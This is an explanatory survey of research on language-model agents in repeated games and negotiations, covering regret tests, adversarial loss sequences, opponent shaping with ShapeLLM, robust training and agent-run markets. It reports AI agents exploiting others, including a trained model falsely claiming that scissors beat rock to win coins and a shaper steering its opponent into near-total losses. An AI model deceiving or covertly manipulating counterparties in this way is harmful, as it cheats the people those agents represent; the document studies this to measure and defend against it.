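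Spreading exploitation over many people weakens punishment, because each person who refuses to be exploited takes a loss while others get most of the benefit. If an agent earns equally from 10,000 people, one person's refusal to deal with it cuts its income by 0.01%. But strangers can still protect each other if they have the right information about a player's past behaviour. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play a trust game with a different partner in each round. Players in one role could profit by cooperating just often enough to make trusting them worthwhile. When partners saw only what such a player had done in the previous round, none of the 27 players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When partners instead saw the player's overall rate of cooperation, 10 of 29 did,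 as did 17 of 29 in a version where players chose their rate in advance.

Partners who saw a player's last move could respond to a defection against someone else, but those who saw an average could accept a player who cooperated 75% of the time as trustworthy enough. A good average can therefore help an exploiter. Partners with no information about past behaviour can't single out an exploiter and can only become more suspicious of everyone in that role.

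An agent that updates its model of each person can keep up with changes in habits, as the car in the 2025 study did. It can also learn from punishment, which a fixed program can't. If it had compared the earnings of the four programs in the 60-round experiment, it would have chosen generosity, but in the 500-round games, where people knew they were playing a computer, it would have chosen extortion. People also respond differently to the same game. In the last ten rounds of the 2014 experiment, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, while just under 14% cooperated fully. An agent that could tell these people apart could be fair to those who refused and keep extorting those who cooperated, so the others' resistance would no longer protect them.

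## Language-model agents as learners and as shapers

A language-model agent uses a language model to read a text description of its situation and choose what to do next. It may face an optimizer that can predict how it adapts, or it may steer another learner itself. Its weaknesses as a learner depend on where it stores what it has learned.

### Three places to keep experience

The *context* is the text the model receives before each choice, including its instructions and the events so far. The model's choices change as the context grows, which is a form of in-context learning. An optimizer can influence this learning through its moves during the session, and the influence ends when the session does.

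Many agents also save notes or summaries and read them in later sessions. An optimizer that gets a misleading lesson into these notes can benefit from it long afterwards. If the notes contain only each action's total payoff, they omit the order of events, so the agent can't tell from them that the other party has recently changed its play. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares ways of representing past play to agents in repeated routing games. It varies whether the history includes other agents' actions or only the agent's own, and whether the feedback is about payoffs or regret.

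Developers can also train a model further on records of its interactions. This changes the parameters, so it affects every copy of the model in every later session. Opponent-shaping algorithms such as LOLA and M-FOS target this kind of learning.

### Measuring regret within the context

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured how well models learn in context. They tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. In each round, the model read every action's losses from all earlier rounds and gave probabilities for its next choice. The researchers told the model in the prompt to use this history, but not how, and never mentioned regret. The basic tasks had two actions, with losses from 0 to 10. Some loss sequences were random, while others followed a steady trend or a wave.

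No finite experiment can show that regret per round goes to zero, so Park, Liu and colleagues devised two tests. One checks whether average regret falls from one round to the next more often than chance would explain. The other fits total regret after $t$ rounds to a curve proportional to $t^{\beta}$, where a $\beta$ below 1 means total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The models passed in most settings, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret rules. The models also did well in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, five other standard types of two-player game, and 100 random games with three or four players. They received only what each of their own actions would have earned in past rounds, not the payoff matrix.

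These tests are lenient. A learner whose average regret keeps falling but levels off at 1 per round is not a no-regret learner, yet it would pass the first test. The fitted exponents are more informative. In runs of 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o had a $\beta$ of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a standard no-regret rule. At those rates, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, and the standard rule about six times as many. GPT-4o received only running totals in these long runs, which may have worsened its performance.

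Park, Liu and colleagues then looked for sequences on which the models fail. They began with a textbook sequence in which two actions alternate in being bad. This defeats any rule that always picks the action with the best total so far, but GPT-4 recognized the alternation and had low regret. They then made the pattern noisier. In each round, one action gave a loss between 9 and 10 and the other gave a loss that shrank towards zero over time, and the two swapped roles every round. A learner that copies the better action from the last round picks the bad one almost every time, and over many rounds it loses about twice as much as if it never switched. On this sequence, neither test could rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

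The same happened against an adversary that saw the model's probabilities before setting the losses, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. One of the two actions must then average a loss of 5 or less per round, while a model that puts nearly all its probability on one action loses nearly 10. Standard no-regret rules can keep regret low even against this adversary. The failure matters most in zero-sum games, where a learner's low regret prevents the optimizer from gaining a fixed amount per round. An optimizer facing these models may be able to make such gains.

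Newer models may do better, but the evidence is thin. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) still describe regret minimization as unsolved for current language models. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025, which can't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave. But *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that a reasoning model can infer the other player's strategy from its moves and learn to best respond, so that repeated play eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium. Its experiments use Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, playing against itself in five repeated games. A model that reasons this way should notice a planned change of play sooner than one that adds up past payoffs. It would still best respond to a commitment, so an optimizer could lead it to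 the Stackelberg outcome.

### Why predicting text might produce low regret

GPT-4 has low regret in most tasks, although nobody trained it to minimize regret. Park, Liu and colleagues propose that this comes from the way people's choices appear in training text. Suppose a text records that someone clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, and later names B as that person's favourite. The clicks are noisy evidence of the preferences that the stated favourite reflects. A model that learns to predict the favourite from the clicks has to add up the evidence and allow for uncertainty.

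Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Park, Liu and colleagues prove that such a model chooses its next action by

$$a_{t+1}=\arg\min_{a}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i(a)+\eta_t\,\varepsilon(a)\Bigr],$$

where $\ell_i(a)$ is the loss of action $a$ in round $i$, $\varepsilon(a)$ is random noise and $\eta_t$ sets its size. The model adds up past losses, disturbs the totals a little and picks the lowest. Economists use this *quantal response* to describe imperfect human decisions, and computer scientists know it as *follow the perturbed leader*, a no-regret rule. The training data contain only stable preferences, yet the resulting rule has low regret even when losses change.

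The developers of these models have not published their training data, so this remains a hypothesis. Park, Liu and colleagues tested it indirectly by estimating the size of the noise from GPT-4's choices and using that estimate to predict GPT-4's regret on new sequences. The predictions were good on sequences where GPT-4 had low regret but poor on those where it failed. The formula therefore seems to describe one way GPT-4 behaves, and something else must explain the failures.

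### Could an optimizer steer them?

Follow the perturbed leader is mean-based if the noise grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the noise then rarely reverses a large gap between totals. If language models behave this way, the steering plans for mean-based learners should work on them. Beyond the fitted formula, there is some evidence that they do, since when GPT-4 explained its choices, it often referred to the sum or average of past results and said that it was mixing its actions.

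A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it chooses, though. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 models correctly explained how to solve a task 87% of the time. But in 64% of those cases, the models took the greedy action, the one that had looked best so far, instead of following their explanation.

Schmied and colleagues studied tasks in which a model sees only the payoff of the action it takes. After 50 rounds with ten actions, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters had tried only about 65% of the actions on average, because they settled early on the best one they had found. This resembles a best-so-far learner, and an optimizer could exploit it easily, because the model may never retry an action that does badly the first time. The 2-billion-parameter version instead tended to repeat an action that appeared often in its history,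 even if the reward was low. The number of times an action appeared mattered more than what it earned, so this behaviour is not mean-based.

GPT-4's ability to spot patterns, however, might make it harder to steer. In one of the sequences, two actions alternated as the bad one for a while, and then one of them was bad in every remaining round. GPT-4 did better than any single action would have when it saw the full history, but much worse than standard no-regret rules when it saw only running totals. A steering plan also relies on a sudden change of play, which a model that sees the full history might notice and a model that sees only totals would not. An agent's memory format could therefore determine whether an optimizer can steer it.

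None of these studies had an optimizer try a steering plan on a language model, but the three-action game of Deng and colleagues would be a simple way to test this. A 100-round version of the earlier plan, with Top in the first half and Bottom in the second, earns 98 against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. If the optimizer makes the same moves in random order, such a learner often plays Mid and the optimizer loses. Experimenters could run both versions with language models, giving some the full history and others only the totals. A model that recognized the switch would soon move to Mid, and the optimizer would then lose 2 in each further round of Bottom. The models would need to see what every action would have earned, since the plan depends on totals for actions they did not take.

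### Training a model on its regret

Developers could train a model for low regret rather than rely on pre-training to produce it. Ideally, they would minimize its regret on the worst possible sequence of losses, but finding that sequence is usually impractical. Park, Liu and colleagues instead sample many sequences and give more weight to those with high regret. Suppose three sequences produce regrets of 1, 2 and 4. Weighting each regret by its own value gives an average of 3, while weighting it by its fourth power gives about 3.9. With more samples and higher powers, the average approaches the worst case. The method doesn't require anyone to label the correct actions.

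Park, Liu and colleagues used this *regret-loss* to train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These networks took in numbers rather than text. After training, they had about as little regret as standard rules, including on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 still had lower regret in the repeated games.

Extending this to language is harder because training can't easily trace regret back through the words a model generates. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model play the same task several times, train it to imitate the runs with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning, and repeat the process. They report that several small open models and GPT-4o mini improved, and that some of the gains carried over to longer tasks, more actions and new scenarios. When losses are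 partly random, however, the runs with the lowest regret may be the luckiest rather than the best reasoned.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses regret more specifically. A poker-solving program computes how much better or worse each action is than the current mixture of actions, and the language model receives a reward based on this comparison. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so low external regret is enough to protect the model there.

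In other games it isn't enough, and training for low external regret could even make an agent easier to steer. Park and Ozdaglar study a network with a single attention layer, a much simplified language model. They show that one solution of regret-loss training chooses its probabilities by

$$\pi_t=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Bigr),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and $k$ is a learning rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$. This is the multiplicative weights rule, which an optimizer can manipulate when the learner has three or more actions. A developer who trained away the failures that Park, Liu and colleagues found might therefore end up with a textbook target for steering.

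Park and Ozdaglar also propose a training objective based on swap regret. In one solution, which matches Blum and Mansour's method, a separate part of the attention layer runs each copy of the no-regret rule. If the result carried over to real agents, it would remove the long-run gains from steering. It is still far from that, because the theorems show only that these solutions are *stationary points*, where small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the objective. They don't show that training would find them, or that a large language model would behave the same way.

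### ShapeLLM

All of these experiments treat language models as learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether a language model can also shape another language model. Their algorithm, ShapeLLM, follows the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER but stores the shaper's memory as text. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and both trained with PPO.

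A training cycle consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent received the rules and the last pair of moves, and it updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also received a count of how often each pair of moves had occurred since the start of the cycle. It updated only after all five episodes, to increase its total payoff over the cycle. After 200 to 300 rounds of training, each pair played 100 test games.

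In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In chicken, a player who goes straight against one who swerves gets 3, and the one who swerves gets 1. Two who swerve get 2 each, and two who go straight lose 5 each. In stag hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. Someone who hunts a stag alone gets 0, and the other player gets 3. The table shows average payoffs per round over five training runs, or ten for the chicken and stag hunt baselines. The last column shows the calculated maximum that a fixed policy could earn against a learner that best responds.

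| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent | Most a commitment could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

In chicken and stag hunt, the shaper got nearly as much as commitment alone could bring. In chicken, if one player always goes straight, the other's best reply is to swerve, and the shaper sharply reduced its own swerving early in training. The naive pairs averaged 2 each only because the player who ended up with 3 varied from pair to pair. In stag hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags, which left both players much better off.

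In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, by contrast, the shaper earned more than any commitment could against a best responder. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs imply that the opponent cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected in about 97% of them. The opponent would have received at least 1 by always defecting, so the outcome fails both the no-shaping test and the security test. In matching pennies, the opponent lost almost every round, although random play would have guaranteed it an average of 0.

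These scores are from the end of training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated much more at first, then cut back sharply. It held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Its average score over all of training must have been lower than 3.96. The opponent may have kept cooperating because it had almost stopped defecting, so it rarely had a chance to learn that defecting scored higher. Experimenters could check this by freezing the shaper and training the opponent for longer. If the opponent soon learned to defect, the shaper's high score would have been temporary and due to the opponent's slow learning.

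In matching pennies, naive learners at the normal learning rate settled on fixed choices instead of mixing, so Garcia Segura and colleagues made the learner's rate ten times lower for this game. That may have helped the shaper, because a slower learner also takes longer to correct its mistakes.

To test whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of all moves so far in the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the starting policies decided the outcome rather than the information. The better-informed player initially got 2.60 and the other 1.38, but when the researchers changed the words that stood for the other player's actions, which altered that player's initial habits, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the other 3.00. The shaper still got nearly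 3 against an opponent with those same words.

They also varied the opponent's starting policy in all three competitive games by choosing different words for its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 per round, and the shaper earned at least 3.95 against each. In chicken, the opponents got 1.00, 1.01 and 1.05, in order from most to least likely to swerve at the start. In both games, opponents that started out more defiant did slightly better, though in the prisoner's dilemma the differences are within the margin of error. In matching pennies, the starting policy made no clear difference.

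Each of these shapers trained with the opponent it would later face, in some cases with different training settings. The results therefore show that ShapeLLM can learn to exploit several kinds of naive learner, but not that a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it had not trained with. The experiments also used small models, moves of a single word or letter, and naive learners as opponents. A larger model might be better at shaping or harder to shape, and conversation would let both sides make promises, threats and accusations.

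Shaping also worked when the shaper had a reason to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6. Two naive learners with these payoffs still defected, but the shaper led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this would have made cooperation its best move even against a defector, so the opponent could have exploited the shaper.

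### Shaping without special training

A frontier model might shape a learner without being trained to, since it may already know about tit-for-tat, extortion and how neural networks learn. The ShapeLLM experiments can't show whether this happens, because their shaper learned its strategy through hundreds of updates. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* comes closer, because it studies models that infer an opponent's strategy and plan for later rounds without extra training. But a model can best respond to a fixed strategy without choosing its moves for their effect on the other side's learning.

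Prompts can produce part of what shaping requires. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, an untrained model instructed to reciprocate played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but similar instructions did not produce reliable cooperation in two negotiation games. Reciprocating can induce a learner to cooperate, but it only requires the model to commit to a policy, not to understand that the other side is learning.

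A direct experiment would pair a frontier model with a small model that updates between matches. The experimenters would tell the frontier model that its opponent learns, but not how to use this fact. They would then replay the frontier model's policies to a new learner in a different order. If the gains disappeared, the frontier model would have been steering the learner.

### Teaching models to resist exploitation

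*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce exploitation by itself, so a model doesn't have to understand its opponent to exploit it. When copies of a model were trained against each other, each to raise its own score, they became greedy in all three games tested. This happened with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even though all of them started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

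The most demanding of the three games was Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide some coins. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins it should get. If the proposals add up to more than the total, the game scales them down in proportion. The players do best together if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Since the hands change every round, both gain over time.

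The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, to make it seem that it valued the coins more than its opponent did. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with low reasoning effort, gave a similar result.

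The weaker model won here because only it could adapt. It found a mistake that GPT-OSS-120B kept making. It could not steer GPT-OSS-120B's learning, because GPT-OSS-120B did not learn across matches. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B might have caught the false claim, but a developer who deploys a fixed model gives every opponent unlimited time to look for such mistakes.

To make models more robust, the researchers made two main additions to Advantage Alignment, which had previously trained only small networks. They compared each game with others that had the same random events, such as the same hands, to reduce the effect of luck. They also had each agent play against earlier versions of itself so that it didn't adapt only to its latest opponent. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained for their own payoff and agents trained for the sum of both payoffs.

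| Agent in Trust-and-Split | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for its own payoff (greedy)** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Trained for the sum of payoffs** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Compared with unconditional cooperation, Advantage Alignment scores about 8 points lower with cooperative partners and about 9 points higher against a greedy agent. An agent that expects greedy opponents less than half of the time, and otherwise meets its own kind, would therefore score higher as an unconditional cooperator. But unconditional cooperation gives agents a reason to be greedy, since a greedy agent scores 50.6 against unconditional cooperators and only 27.5 against another greedy agent. Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9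 to their 37.1.

The researchers then trained a new model to earn as much as it could against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new model learned to cooperate, because the fixed agent punished greedy proposals and returned to cooperation once the other side did. This is good evidence that a reciprocating policy can remove the incentive to exploit an agent, at least for an attacker that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

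The training is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Advantage Alignment also requires the other agent's payoffs, which a developer has in a simulation but rarely for a real competitor.

The robust agents also stopped updating their parameters before the test, so a shaper could not influence their training. If a developer kept training them on their interactions, an opponent like ShapeLLM might gradually teach them to be more generous. Experimenters could test this by training a shaper against two copies of an Advantage Alignment agent, one fixed and one that continues to learn. Both copies would start with the same policy, so if the shaper earned more from the one that kept learning, the continued training would be the cause.

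## Stronger language models bargaining with weaker ones

The ShapeLLM shaper and its opponent were copies of the same small model that differed only in their training. In commerce, the two sides are more likely to differ in ability, because one can afford a better model. Several studies have measured how much that difference is worth in a negotiation.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Sixty-nine volunteers from the San Francisco office each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the volunteers.

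Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus one in which agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after answering a survey.

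Since chance decided who got which model, Anthropic could estimate what Opus was worth to the same person or for the same item.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling an item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying an item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
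| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The two price effects add up, so by these estimates an item sells for $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. This is a large difference for goods with a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. A person who made five or six deals at a disadvantage of about $2.50 each would lose roughly $14 over the week.

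Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so part of it probably reflects differences in what the agents bought. Anthropic points out that the agents chose which deals to pursue and that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, so even the estimates for the same item may not measure haggling alone.

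The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that ran the study and made the models they were judging. Random assignment keeps their enthusiasm from biasing the price comparison, but it does less to protect the satisfaction ratings, which might have been lower among people with no stake in the product.

### Losses that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku.

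That split is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the group was small, and the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The rankings therefore don't show whether people can recognize the better result when they see both. The fairness ratings showed no difference, and they are closer to what an owner would experience, because a real market runs only once.

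A seller who gets $9 for an old lamp has little reason to suspect that another agent would have got $12. In the extortion experiments, people refused to cooperate because they could see the other side defect. An owner here sees only an acceptable price, so they have nothing to punish and no reason to change agents. Owners also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by aggressive sellers.

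### What a weak agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargained over real products, from electronics to houses, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The experimenters varied the buyer's budget from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

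They estimated what a weak agent costs its owner by using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases in which every pairing below reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
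| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak sellers earn about 9.5% less and weak buyers pay about 2% more. The 9.5% understates the sellers' lost profit, because it is a percentage of the sale price and their costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the changes in the last column, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases.

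Some of the losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers also revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they were instructed not to unless necessary. If the budget was above the retail price, the seller could then ask for more than the retail price, and the buyer sometimes accepted. The seller didn't have to train the buyer over several deals for this to work.

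### When the provider matters more than the rank

In both studies, the better model usually got the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in 9,840 negotiations between nine newer models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each side's share of the *surplus*, the profit the two sides make together, shows who got the better deal.

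When two OpenAI models bargained, the stronger one did better in both roles. The buyer got 35.2% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and 52.3% when they swapped roles. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing.

The next table shows the buyer's share, in percent, when the three providers' top models bargained with each other or with a copy of themselves. Liang and Xu don't state the 59.1 figure, but it follows from their other figures.

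| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share of any buyer against every seller and the smallest share of any seller against every buyer, so no single ranking of bargaining strength fits the results. Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest buyer in deals between providers, where it averaged 66.7%. But that average is raised by its purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's average as a buyer includes no seller that weak.

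They conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability rank. That is almost true by design for these pairings, since all three models were their providers' best and so had the same rank. The study never paired a weak model from one provider with a strong model from another, so it doesn't show that a provider's bargaining style could outweigh a large gap in ability. It does show that an owner can't tell from a model's general standing how it will do in a particular role against a particular opponent.

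The prompt had a larger effect than either. It gave both agents a number for each side, which was the share of a deal's value that side would keep after each round of delay. In the deals between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was patient and the seller was not, and about 26% in the reverse case. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference in Project Deal, but those instructions were private, whereas both agents here knew the patience numbers and could treat them as facts about the game. If one side announces that it is patient and the other believes it, the announcement works much like a commitment. In a real negotiation, the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

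Weaker models also made more basic errors. The lowest tier accepted loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top. Nearly all of these deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that don't reason step by step before answering. The third model in the lowest tier, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does reason first, and its rate was 2.9%. This part of the gap may therefore shrink as weak models improve, while differences in how long a model holds out could remain.

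### Knowing what the other side wants

To steer an opponent, a model would have to use what it knows about the other side to plan a sequence of moves. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether models can do this within a single negotiation. The reasoning model Qwen3-235B played both the buyer and the seller of a car, who negotiated over ten terms, including price, interior, warranty and delivery time. The experimenters gave one side, both sides or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knew that the buyer cared most about the interior, for example, could concede on it in return for a higher price.

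In the results, 0 is the worst deal a side would accept and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained.

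The models had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for how well their written reasoning identified the seller's priorities. But when either side conceded something the other wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred interior or type of car got almost the same price as those who kept it. The final price depended mainly on the first price either side named. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

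The study repeated its main experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may plan better. Each model faced a copy of itself, so the study doesn't measure what a stronger model can do to a weaker one. But it is a reason not to assume that a model with an accurate picture of its opponent also has a plan for using it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. One risk they study is that an agent uses private knowledge of the other side's constraints to set its opening offers and take as much of the surplus as it can. This can happen even if Cosentino and colleagues are right, because a seller who knows the buyer's budget can aim for that number, while a list of priorities is useful only to an agent that can arrange trades across several terms.

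A model can also lose because of fixed habits. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each bargain with a copy of itself over a house. Both sides could accept any price from $225,000 to $235,000. When the models had details of the property, GPT-4.1-nano typically sold it for $235,000, whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position. An opponent that knew of such a habit could exploit it in a single deal. Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested each model only against itself, which doesn't show whether it would beat a weaker one.

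### A bargaining advantage without steering

A stronger agent could have made all the gains in these studies against an opponent it met only once, by finding better deals, holding out longer, asking what the other side's budget is or benefiting from the other side's arithmetic mistakes. Some of this resembles commitment, such as announced patience or GPT-5.2's longer resistance as a seller, but none of it requires the weaker agent to learn something from one deal that the stronger agent exploits in the next.

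The studies also gave the agents little opportunity for steering. In Project Deal, each run had about 195 deals among more than 2,300 possible pairs of agents, so few pairs can have dealt with each other often. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and of Liang and Xu, each negotiation started afresh. The studies show a bargaining advantage, but they leave open whether a strong model would steer a weaker one's learning rule if it had the chance.

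*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can help explain the bargaining advantage. It has 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent whose behaviour follows a fixed formula. Each model plays once with only the opponent's offers and messages, once with the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would infer from them, and once with the truth about the opponent's limits and urgency. A model that does much better with the probabilities had been misreading its opponent, while one that still does badly when it knows the truth is using the information poorly.

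An opponent can be steered only if it adapts, and current models may adapt very little. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two Gemini-2.5-Flash agents negotiated 20 times, with records of their past negotiations in context. In most pairings, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. This suggests the agents learned little, although the split could also have stayed the same because both improved equally.

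Liu and colleagues report better results when an agent uses a second model to predict the opponent's behavior from past negotiations, tests several offers against that prediction and picks the best. They based this method on a rule equivalent to follow the perturbed leader. The textbook version of that rule is mean-based, so helping a weak agent to adapt could also make it easier to steer. An opponent might make generous concessions in early deals until the second model predicts them, and then stop. Nobody has shown that the language-model version reacts slowly enough for this to work.

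Memory can also mislead an agent in a simpler way. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of business in which an agent buys repeatedly from the same suppliers, each with a hidden minimum price. An agent that remembers the best price it has had from a supplier can open the next negotiation at or below it. But some suppliers are fraudulent and refuse to go below a deliberately inflated minimum, so a buyer that relies on its records learns to expect too high a price.

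### An experiment that could detect steering

Experimenters could have a strong and a weak model bargain 40 times, with new goods and private values each time. The weaker model would write notes after each deal and read them before the next. In the control, the experimenters would delete those notes before every deal. The stronger model would keep its notes in both versions, so it could discover the weaker model's fixed habits equally well. Any advantage it still had in the control could not come from steering what the weaker model learns between deals.

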